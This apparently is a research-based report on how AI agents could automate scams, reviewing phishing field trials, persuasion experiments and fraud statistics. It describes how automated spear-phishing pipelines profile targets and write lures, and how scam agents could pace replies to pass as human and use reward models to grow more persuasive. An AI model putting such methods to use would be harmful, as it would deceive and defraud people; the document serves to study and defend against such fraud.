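# Social engineering run end to end by autonomous AI agents

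## The stages of a scam and how much of each can be automated

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access, rather than breaking into machines directly. For example, a social engineer might phone a company's help desk, claim to be an employee who has lost her password, and ask for a new one. When the aim is money, social engineering is usually called a scam. US federal agencies have not agreed on a definition of a scam, but *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), presented to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, offers a workable one. It defines a scam as a method of fraud that uses deception or manipulation for financial gain.

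Software has sent identical scam emails in bulk for decades, but once a target wrote back, a person had to answer questions and talk the target through the payment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write those answers. If they can also choose the victims and collect the money, a scam no longer needs human workers. Much of what now protects people from scams depends on scammers needing those workers.

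### The main forms

Phishing is the form people report most often. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, defines it as unsolicited emails, texts and calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details. Security researchers usually use "phishing" for messages sent to many people alike and "spear phishing" for messages tailored to one recipient.

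In phone impersonation, the caller claims to be from a bank, a government office or a computer company's support desk. In marketplace fraud, a seller takes payment and ships nothing, or a buyer takes delivery and never pays. Business payment fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, targets companies that make regular wire transfers. The criminals take over an email account, phone number or video-meeting account that the staff trust and use it to redirect a payment.

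Romance-baiting is a slower scam in which the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. The investment site shows invented profits, and when the victim tries to withdraw them, the operators demand invented taxes and fees. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) divide the scam into the hook (first contact), the line (building trust) and the sinker (taking the money). They avoid the older name, "pig butchering", because it dehumanises the victims. Criminal groups run much of this trade from scam compounds, which are guarded sites where they force many workers, often trafficking victims, to run online scams.

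### One victim, six steps

Joan Pruitt is a fictional 68-year-old retired school secretary in Ohio with $140,000 in savings. The scam she faces is common. In June, the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, reported that some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their money to "protect" it.

The scammer first has to choose a victim. He buys a list of phone numbers and looks for people who are likely to have savings and to answer the phone. In the economics of fraud, a false positive is a person on whom the scammer spends effort but who never pays. A scammer who works by hand has time for only a limited number of them.

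The next stage is research. The scammer learns from Joan's public social media page where she banks, that her husband died two years ago, and that her son lives in Oregon. Many scammers skip this step because researching everyone on a list takes too long.

First contact is a text message in the bank's name that asks Joan whether she approved a $1,900 payment and gives a link to dispute it. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), text messages were the contact method people reported most often in 2025, although scams that began on social media took the most money, over $2 billion. Joan follows the link and enters her number. The click rate, a common measure in phishing experiments, is the share of recipients who do this, not the share who lose money.

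Then a calm man from the "fraud department" phones her. He knows her name and branch. He keeps her on the line for an hour, answers every doubt, and advises her not to discuss the matter with branch staff because, he says, one of them is under investigation. In a romance-baiting scam, this conversation stage would take weeks.

The scammer then makes the request, telling Joan to move her savings to a "safe account" while the bank investigates. She logs in on her own phone with her own password and sends the money. This is an authorised payment scam, a fraud in which the victim makes the payment personally. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual warning signs, such as a strange device or an odd login time, are absent because the bank sees a genuine customer. It cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest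 banks behind the payment network Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023.

The conversion rate is the share of people who pay after taking the first step, such as clicking a link. Suppose a scammer texts 1,000 people, 100 follow the link and two pay. His click rate is 10% and his conversion rate is 2%. A tool that doubled the clicks would earn him nothing extra if none of the new clickers paid.

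Last, the scammer has to move the money. The "safe account" belongs to a money mule, a person whose bank account receives and passes on stolen money. This mule is a student who answered an advertisement for a "payments assistant" and believes he has a job. The student forwards Joan's savings as cryptocurrency the same afternoon. Mule accounts are hard to replace once a bank learns of them, and scammers reveal the account details only late in a conversation, when they believe the victim is real. This is why some people practice scambaiting, which means posing as a victim to waste a scammer's time or extract details such as mule accounts.

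### What an agent could take over

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, then tune it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Whoever deploys it can add standing instructions that set its role, tone and persona. It can draw on what the other person wrote earlier, up to a length limit. Gressel and colleagues note that training on fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges gives such models the language of empathy and rapport, though they have no genuine emotions.

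A language model on its own only produces text. An autonomous agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, a list of tools (such as a web browser and an email account) and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action. The software carries it out, adds the result to the record and passes everything back to the model, and then the cycle repeats. Stored notes allow the agent to resume a conversation days later.

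In Joan's case, the first five steps consist of reading, writing and talking, and an agent can do all of those through the same channels the caller used. Experiments are needed to show how well it does each one, and the results may differ between a text message and an hour-long phone call. Moving the money is different because a bank account needs an account holder who can pass an identity check. An agent could recruit the student and send him instructions, but the scheme would still need him. Cryptocurrency loosens this constraint because anybody can open a wallet without a bank, though turning the proceeds back into spendable cash may still take people. Complaints involving cryptocurrency made up $11.4 billion of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

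Automation therefore comes in degrees, and three are worth keeping apart:

- A drafting tool. A person runs the scam and uses a model to write messages, translate replies or produce a fake photograph or voice.
- A partial agent. Software runs some of the stages unattended, for instance the first message and a fortnight of chat, and then hands the victim to a person.
- End-to-end automation. Software runs every stage of the attack, from choosing the target to collecting the money, without a human operator. A duped mule does not count as an operator, since he directs nothing.

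Most claims about "AI scams" concern AI as a drafting tool. The FBI's chapter on AI describes chat generators that write emails in a chief executive's style, scripts for fake romantic partners, cloned voices and faked celebrity videos, nearly all used by human criminals. The chapter also says investment scammers use AI to "generate thousands of conversations that appear different to each prospective victim", but does not specify whether a worker pastes in suggested replies or an agent chats unattended.

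Research papers more often concern agents that automate part of a scam, even when their wording suggests more. Gressel and colleagues tested an agent on a week of trust-building and concluded that romance-baiting "may be amenable to full-scale LLM automation". Their result supports that for the middle of the scam. In the compounds they studied, junior workers build the trust and then pass the victim to senior staff, who take the money, so an agent could replace the juniors without changing the rest of the business. Satyam and colleagues write that scammers have moved on to "fully agentic conversational systems", but the phrase covers only the conversation, not the choice of targets. They also assume this move as a premise of their mathematical model of scammers and scambaiters, and did not set out to measure how many scammers have made it.

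### How much money is at stake

The FBI's complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. That total includes ransomware and other break-ins. The FBI's closest category to social engineering is cyber-enabled fraud, at $17.7 billion. The FTC counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for the same year. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's.

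The FBI's crime types correspond roughly to the forms of scam described above:

| Form | FBI crime type | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentions AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $10.3 million |
| Phone impersonation | Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $19.5 million |
| Phone impersonation | Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $7.1 million |
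| Marketplace fraud | Non-payment/non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $3.7 million |
| Romance-baiting | Investment | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $632.0 million |
| Romance-baiting | Confidence/romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $19.0 million |
| Business payment fraud | Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $30.3 million |

The FBI's crime types match kinds of scam only loosely. The FBI files each complaint under a single type, so a romance-baiting case can land in either of two rows. The investment row also includes ordinary Ponzi schemes. The losses recorded for phishing look small, probably because phishing is so often only the first step of a crime that the FBI records under another type.

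These figures include only reported losses, and most victims do not report. The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15% of fraud victims go to law enforcement. A later study cited by the FTC found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) shows how much estimates of total fraud losses depend on the assumed reporting rate. An economist had compared customer records from nine FTC fraud cases with the complaints database. On average, 2.0% of customers had complained in cases where the typical loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. In 2024, people reported $154 million in losses below $1,000 and $12.6 billion in losses above it. Dividing these sums by 0.020 and 0.067 gives about $7.7 billion and $188 billion, which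 together make up the FTC's upper estimate of $195.9 billion. The estimate falls to $31.3 billion if everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. Losses of that size account for 93% of the reported money, and none of the nine cases had an average loss that high, so the sixfold range depends almost entirely on a reporting rate that the study did not measure.

Newer estimates are no more precise. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the FTC's latest estimate, which is that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. They reported about $3 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives a single figure of $148 billion for all ages, a little over seven times the FBI's figure.

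The AI figures are even weaker. In 2025, the first year it kept such a count, the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints with some AI element and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The FBI includes a complaint in this count if it refers to artificial intelligence. Joan's complaint would not be included, because she can't know whether a model wrote the text message or whether the calm man on the phone was a real person. The count can also include people who lost money in a bogus "AI trading" scheme, even if no AI was used to deceive them.

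The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes from the gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably do not, but the gap would look the same if scammers rarely used AI. The rise in total losses doesn't show how common AI is either, because reported fraud losses roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, by the FTC's figures, before today's chatbots were in wide use. The FBI's label also covers both a scammer who polished one email with a chatbot and an agent that ran the whole fraud, so no official statistic yet measures end-to-end automation.

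### Two assumptions about the attacker

Banks, phone companies and the police built most of their defences with somebody like Joan's caller in mind. They assumed that the attacker is a person who has an accent, needs sleep, can hold only one phone call at a time and may be afraid of prison. They also assumed that attackers are few. A criminal group has to recruit and house each additional scammer, so most people are left alone most of the time, and those with little money are hardly worth an hour on the phone.

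The two assumptions can fail separately. A test meant to expose a machine, or a warning to listen for a hesitant foreign voice, could fail as soon as software can hold the conversation, even if only a handful of criminals use it. A defence that relies on scammers having limited time may fail sooner, while every scammer is still human, if drafting tools and partial agents let each of them work on a hundred targets at once.

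## Researching targets and writing the first message

Because researching each target takes so long, scammers have usually saved tailored messages for a few valuable targets. Language models can now do the searching, reading and writing for a few cents a person, so a scammer could afford to tailor every message.

Researchers have sent automated messages to real inboxes and counted the clicks. In a small trial, these messages did as well as an expert's, but in a much larger one, their click rate was less than half that of hand-written messages.

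### From an email address to a message

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the large trial and describe it in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). Their software starts with an email address, which anyone can copy from a staff directory. It searches the web for the address and downloads the first five results. A language model extracts information about the address's owner from each page and combines it into a profile with a name, a job and some interests. The model then picks a plausible sender from a list of invented ones, such as a conference organiser or a training provider, and writes a short message on a subject that suits the profile. Each message has its own link, so the server can record who clicked.

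These steps run in the same order for everyone. In the smaller trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used an agent that searched, read and decided when it had enough information, usually after two to five sources. Both systems are partial agents, since people chose the targets and wrote the models' instructions, and neither system had to hold a conversation or ask for money.

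Finding the right person is harder than writing to them. For *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) built a similar pipeline on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested each step separately. Most of the tests used people who list their names and accounts on personal websites. The first two rows below instead use addresses from the public archive of staff emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company.

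| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Guess the owner's name from an Enron address | 90.7% |
| Guess the owner's name from an outside address in the same archive | 46.7% |
| Choose the right name from several candidates | 50.7% |
| Find the right LinkedIn profile | 56.7% |
| Find the right Facebook profile | 11.6% |
| Choose a topic that fits the profiles the software found | 85.5% |
| Choose a topic that fits the real person | 50.5% |
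| Write a good email | 93.5% |

The software wrote well almost every time, but about half of its messages were about subjects unrelated to the real recipient. An early mistake about who the recipient is affects everything after it.

Heiding and colleagues report much better results from their agent's research. It produced an accurate and sufficiently detailed profile in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Their participants had already told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, whereas Maroni's pipeline had only the address. Those extra details make it far easier to tell apart two people with the same name. Contact details are easier to collect than interests. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents and security, reports that a system by Kim and colleagues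 collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

### The university trial

Czybik and colleagues ran their trial at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of its regular phishing training. It covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. A week before the first message, the university told all of them that phishing training was coming, sent them teaching material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The messages went out over the following two weeks. The university let them past its spam filter, so the click rates do not reflect filtering.

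A web search found public information for 4,010 of the addresses. It found nothing for the other 3,731, so the software could not personalise messages to those people and they received only generic ones. The researchers randomly picked 100 of the 4,010 people to receive hand-written spear phishing. They sorted the remaining 3,910 into three nearly equal groups by the length of the profile the software had written about each person, then randomly chose 200 people from each group to receive generic messages as a control. That left 3,310 people for automated spear phishing.

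One of the two generic messages was a human-written password reset notice, similar to those in the university's earlier training. The other was an invitation to a staff survey, which the researchers chose from three drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A senior security researcher wrote the 100 personal messages, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. These messages used the same kind of web information and the same invented senders as the software's.

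| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per message sent | Clicks per message delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Hand-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

The hand-written messages had a clearly higher click rate than the automated ones. Only 99 hand-written messages arrived, but even allowing for chance in such a small sample, their true click rate is probably between 17% and 34%, well above the automated rate.

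The researcher also needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100 messages, while the software took about 45 seconds for each one on a single graphics card. The whole run of 4,010 messages cost about $120, or 3 cents a message. In the time the researcher spent on 100 people, the software could have written to more than 900, and at a 10% click rate it would have collected about four times as many clicks as the researcher did. The researchers read every automated message before it went out and removed four with inappropriate content, a check that a criminal could skip.

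### How much the personalisation adds

Czybik and colleagues write that automated spear phishing "almost triples the click rate" and put the factor at 2.74. Several of them work at the Berlin institute BIFOLD, whose announcement, *AI Goes Phishing* (2026), gives both "three times" and 2.4. The correct factor is probably below 2.4.

The factor of 2.74 is the click rate for all spear phishing (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (3.9%). The spear phishing rate includes the hand-written messages, and without them the factor is about 2.6.

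The published rates also mix two denominators. The 10.0% for automated messages is a share of messages sent, while the 3.7% and 4.1% for generic ones are shares of messages delivered. The automated rate changes little when measured the same way, to 10.4% of delivered messages. Counting every rate per message sent would raise the factor to 3.0, but only because the generic messages went to worse addresses and a fifth of the model-written ones never arrived.

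A bigger problem is that the spear phishing went only to people with public information, while 86% of the generic messages went to people without any. The two groups may differ in how often they read email or click on links, whatever the message. Among people with no public information, 3.6% of delivered generic messages got a click, compared with 5.9% among the controls who had public information. Some of the addresses with no trace on the web may belong to people who hardly use them.

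The controls allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers chose them at random from the same three groups as the people who received spear phishing. Counting both generic messages together, and only messages that arrived, the results are:

| Length of profile | Automated spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
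| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All three | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

Automated spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing among comparable people. The ratio is 1.5 against the model-written survey invitation alone and 2.1 against the password notice. These ratios are rough because the controls clicked only 32 times in all. A 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio, calculated from the counts, runs from about 1.25 to 2.5, which makes some gain very likely, but not a near-tripling.

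Even the 1.8 may partly reflect the messages' topics rather than their personal details. The generic messages were about a password and a survey, while most of the automated ones offered conferences, seminars or collaborations. University staff may find an invitation more tempting than a password notice. A generic conference invitation would have been a useful extra control.

### Why long profiles produced fewer clicks

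People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, and personalisation added almost nothing to their click rate. This is surprising, since more information should allow a more convincing message.

Czybik and colleagues think the model used the extra information badly. It paraphrased long profiles and drifted towards general themes, whereas when it had only two or three facts about a person, it repeated them and the message stayed close to what the recipient actually does. The researchers compared the most frequent words in each profile with those in the message. The overlap was a tenth or less in 70% of messages based on long profiles, 65% of those based on short profiles and 62% of those based on medium ones.

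That difference may have lowered the click rate, but it looks too small to have halved it on its own. The researchers also measured what share of each profile's words reappeared in the message, and the median was 17% for long profiles and 18% for the rest. This share would tend to be lower for long profiles anyway, since a short email can fit only so many words.

People with long profiles may be more careful in general. They did not click noticeably less on the generic messages, but the control groups are too small to rule this out. They could also be wary of one kind of message in particular, which the trial did not test. A professor with a long web page, for example, probably already gets many dubious conference invitations and has learned to ignore them.

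I would add errors to the list, because a long profile contains more details that can be wrong.

Two other studies show how much such errors matter.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US for their job, their duties, a coworker's name and a current project. GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight phishing emails, with four levels of personal detail. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email named only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it included the coworker and the project. They knew the emails were simulated phishing, so these figures measure stated intentions, not clicks. In written comments, participants said that details matching their daily work made a message convincing, while wrong or vague ones gave it away. One email stood out to a participant because it mentioned lesson plans,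 which weren't part of the job.

Maroni saw the same thing in a trial using the real inboxes of 28 students. Eight of the 23 students whose names the software got right clicked, and none of the five whose names it got wrong did. Seven of the 14 students who received a message on a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the other 14. These groups are tiny, but the results fit the comments that Francia and colleagues collected.

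### The trial that found parity with experts

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The sign-up form mentioned targeted marketing emails but not phishing. The researchers then assigned the volunteers at random to four groups:

- The control group received an adapted spam email about a research workshop, and 12% clicked.
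- A second group received an email by human phishing experts, and 54% clicked.
- A third group received fully automated emails. GPT-4o did the research, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the writing, and 54% clicked.
- The last group received automated emails that two of the researchers could correct before sending, and 56% clicked.

Human correction took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per message but added no measurable benefit. About 40% of the people who received automated emails said the personal content made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

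The software and the experts got similar results, but the experts did not research anyone individually. They wrote one email inviting recipients to join a cross-disciplinary research project and sent it to the whole group. It suited an audience of students and researchers, and the authors expect it would do badly with a more varied one. A formatting error also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes the experts' 54% click rate an uncertain benchmark.

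### Why the two trials disagree

The two trials compared automation with different kinds of human work, so both results can be true. In Braunschweig, an expert read about each person and wrote to that person alone, and the software got less than half the expert's click rate. In the smaller trial, experts wrote one good email for everybody, and the software matched it. Neither trial tested automation against an expert with unlimited time. The Braunschweig expert beat the software with only seven minutes. When Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the software's work by hand, they needed about 34 minutes per target, though they did this for only four people.

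The smaller trial had about 25 people in each group, too few to detect even a large difference between the experts and the software. Its figures are compatible with the experts doing anywhere from nearly 28 percentage points better than the software to nearly 28 points worse.

The studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues used small open models that could run on their own hardware, partly to protect the staff's privacy. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles. Heiding and colleagues used two of the strongest commercial models of 2024. The difference in models probably explains some of the software's poor performance against the expert in Braunschweig, but nobody can say how much without a trial that changes only the model.

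The other gap, between 10% and 54%, is mostly explained by recruitment and warning. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted emails and had described their interests in advance. The university staff had not volunteered and had just been reminded to look out for phishing. Even the plain control email in the smaller trial got 12%, about three times the generic rate in Braunschweig. The Braunschweig figures are the better guide for an unsuspecting office worker, though the true rate is probably somewhat higher because a real attacker sends no warning.

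### Have newer models done better?

Czybik and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Julian Hazell, who used language models to write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament for a few cents each, but never sent them. In early trials that did send messages, those written by people did better than those written by AI. Maroni summarises one by Heiding's group, with 112 participants, in which GPT-4's emails got 30–44% of recipients to click, while emails that people wrote by an established method got 69–79%. SecurityWeek gives the result of a 2023 IBM test as 14% for the human message and 11% for the AI one.

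Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has published the longest series of comparisons. The figures in its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* compare AI messages with those of its red team, the specialists who write simulated attacks:

| Date | Human messages | AI messages |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| November 2024 | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| March 2025 | 2.25% | 2.78% |

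The company concludes that AI has overtaken its experts, a conclusion it has an interest in reaching. But the AI rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, and AI came out ahead because the experts' rate fell by almost half. Users may have become more alert over those two years while the AI messages improved enough to make up for it, but the rates alone can't show whether this happened.

Heiding and colleagues found stronger evidence of improvement when they graded the emails. They would have left 71% of the 2024 messages unchanged, compared with 25% of the 2023 messages.

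Trials with newer models are scarce. Maroni's, one of the few from 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already an older, cheaper model by then. Eight of the 28 students who received its personalised emails clicked, against one of the 27 who received a generic one. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Maroni did not assign people to the two groups at random. The students who received personalised emails had volunteered through a form in cybersecurity and machine-learning courses, while the others came from a list from the university's IT department. The generic emails also went out about three weeks later.

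Other recent studies have avoided sending emails to real inboxes. Like the study by Francia and colleagues, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to judge emails instead, and says that sending them to unsuspecting targets would raise "substantial ethical concerns". So the best field data come from models that are now about two years old. The main weaknesses of those models were finding the right person and making use of a long profile, and better models should improve on both. How much that would raise the click rate is not yet known.

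### What a click leaves out

In the Braunschweig trial, the link opened a page that immediately explained the training. The page didn't ask for a password or payment, so the trial couldn't measure how many of the people who clicked would have given one. Heiding and colleagues also found no credible estimate of that share, and they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing in their profit model.

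The conversion rate may also depend on the message. A few people in Braunschweig who clicked an automated email answered a survey afterward, and they rated curiosity as their strongest motive. Someone who opens a conference page out of curiosity may still refuse to log in. But a message that mentions the recipient's real job may make the next request more believable.

Some recorded clicks come from security tools that open links to check them. Maroni excluded three such visits from the personalised group and one from the generic group. Some of these visits probably came from suspicious recipients who were testing the link.

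The trials also tested only emails to university staff and students, not text messages to retired people like Joan. The click rate matters a good deal to an attacker who wants to get into an organisation's network, because one careless employee may be enough. But a romance-baiting scammer who wants Joan's savings needs her to reply to the first message and keep talking, more than to click a link. Only one trial, Maroni's, reports replies, and just three of its 28 students wrote back. Two of them corrected a mistake about themselves, and the third had recognised the phishing.

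## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and why

Once a target answers the first message, the scammer has to hold a conversation and lead it to a request. Researchers can't ethically defraud people to study this stage, so the best evidence comes from experiments that tested whether AI could change political opinions or raise money for charity.

In those experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared reading a persuasive 200-word text written by a language model with discussing an issue with the model. The discussion shifted opinions 41% more than the text with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5.

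### AI against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans who had good reason to try hard. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, or the University of Oxford. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans for all four before collecting data.

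In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

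The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader:

- Random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The best tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- Selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone would argue about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.
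- Professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

The best performer in each of the last three groups won £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned around £8 per conversation, depending on how well they did compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
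|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they gained only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The table understates how much AI's lead shrank, because the 4.6 it gives for the lead before coaching comes from an analysis that pools three experiments. Measured on the same basis as the 4.1 after coaching, the earlier lead was 6.0.

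Even the best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Of the people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This drop matters much less to a scammer than to a political campaign, because a scam victim has to believe the story only until the money is gone.

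### A test with real money

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour to raise money for the same charity by text chat. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, which took a median of ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

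Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, since much of their experience probably came from speaking to people rather than typing.

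### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the result, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and wait as long as a human would. Its replies averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, so length and speed together account for its whole lead over the best humans.

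Long, fast replies are probably more persuasive because they can contain more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost all of the variation in how far opinions moved. Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much.

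The role of the number of claims is less certain than the slowed-AI result, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or slow AI but did not vary the number of claims on its own. Each claim might add a little, or a larger number might make it more likely that one of them convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list of reasons as a sign of a good case.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false. Both findings are bad news for potential scam victims, because a scammer's story is false from the start.

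### What disguise costs a scammer

An agent posing as a person in a text chat can't send 300 words in under a second without giving itself away. It has to write at roughly the length and pace of the slowed AI, so it loses the advantage that put AI ahead of the experts and should be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The slower pace helps with the disguise, and participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale.

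Expert-level persuasion from an AI would still be cheap for a criminal. The coached debaters cost £30 an hour plus about £10 a conversation, and had about 16 hours of paid preparation. The slowed AI wrote about 350 words in a typical conversation, which a commercial model can produce for a few cents. The pauses add almost no cost, because the same software can talk to other people in the meantime.

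Some scams may not need to give up any of the advantage. A fake bank website could offer Joan a "virtual assistant" that is openly a machine and answers at full length. In email fraud, a long message looks normal, and the sender could plausibly have spent an hour on it. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell from it how much of the AI's lead would remain if its messages were long but slow.

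How AI compares with human scammers is less certain than how it compares with debaters. The chat software blocked copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A worker in a scam compound can paste from a script and may get through more material than a debater who has to compose every line. No experiment has yet compared AI with experienced scammers, who may be better or worse than debaters at this kind of persuasion.

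### How a system learns from its conversations

A language model can adapt within a conversation without special training, for example by answering an objection or dropping an argument that isn't working. Learning across conversations takes an extra step, because the model doesn't remember which past conversations succeeded.

The levers study, which also appeared in *Science* in 2025, shows one way to make a model more persuasive. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults and covered 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues first collected 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much the participant's opinion changed. They used these to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be at a given point in a conversation. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the software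 sent the highest-scoring one.

Using a reward model to choose between drafts raised the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points on average. One small model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from. Training open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no clear gain.

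Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also found that small models became more persuasive after reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to make successful behaviour more likely. They trained the models in artificial settings built from records of people persuading each other, so the result is weaker evidence about live conversations.

A scammer can measure success by whether the victim paid, but payments are rare. At the 2% conversion rate in the earlier example, 56,283 conversations would produce only about 1,100 payments, and a small group would take a long time to collect that many. The group could train on more common events instead, such as whether the person kept replying or agreed to move to another app, but a model that is good at keeping people talking may not be good at getting them to pay. Once the group had a useful reward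 model, all its agents could use it immediately, whereas it has to train each new human worker.

The levers study also compared simpler methods:

- **Instructions.** Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.
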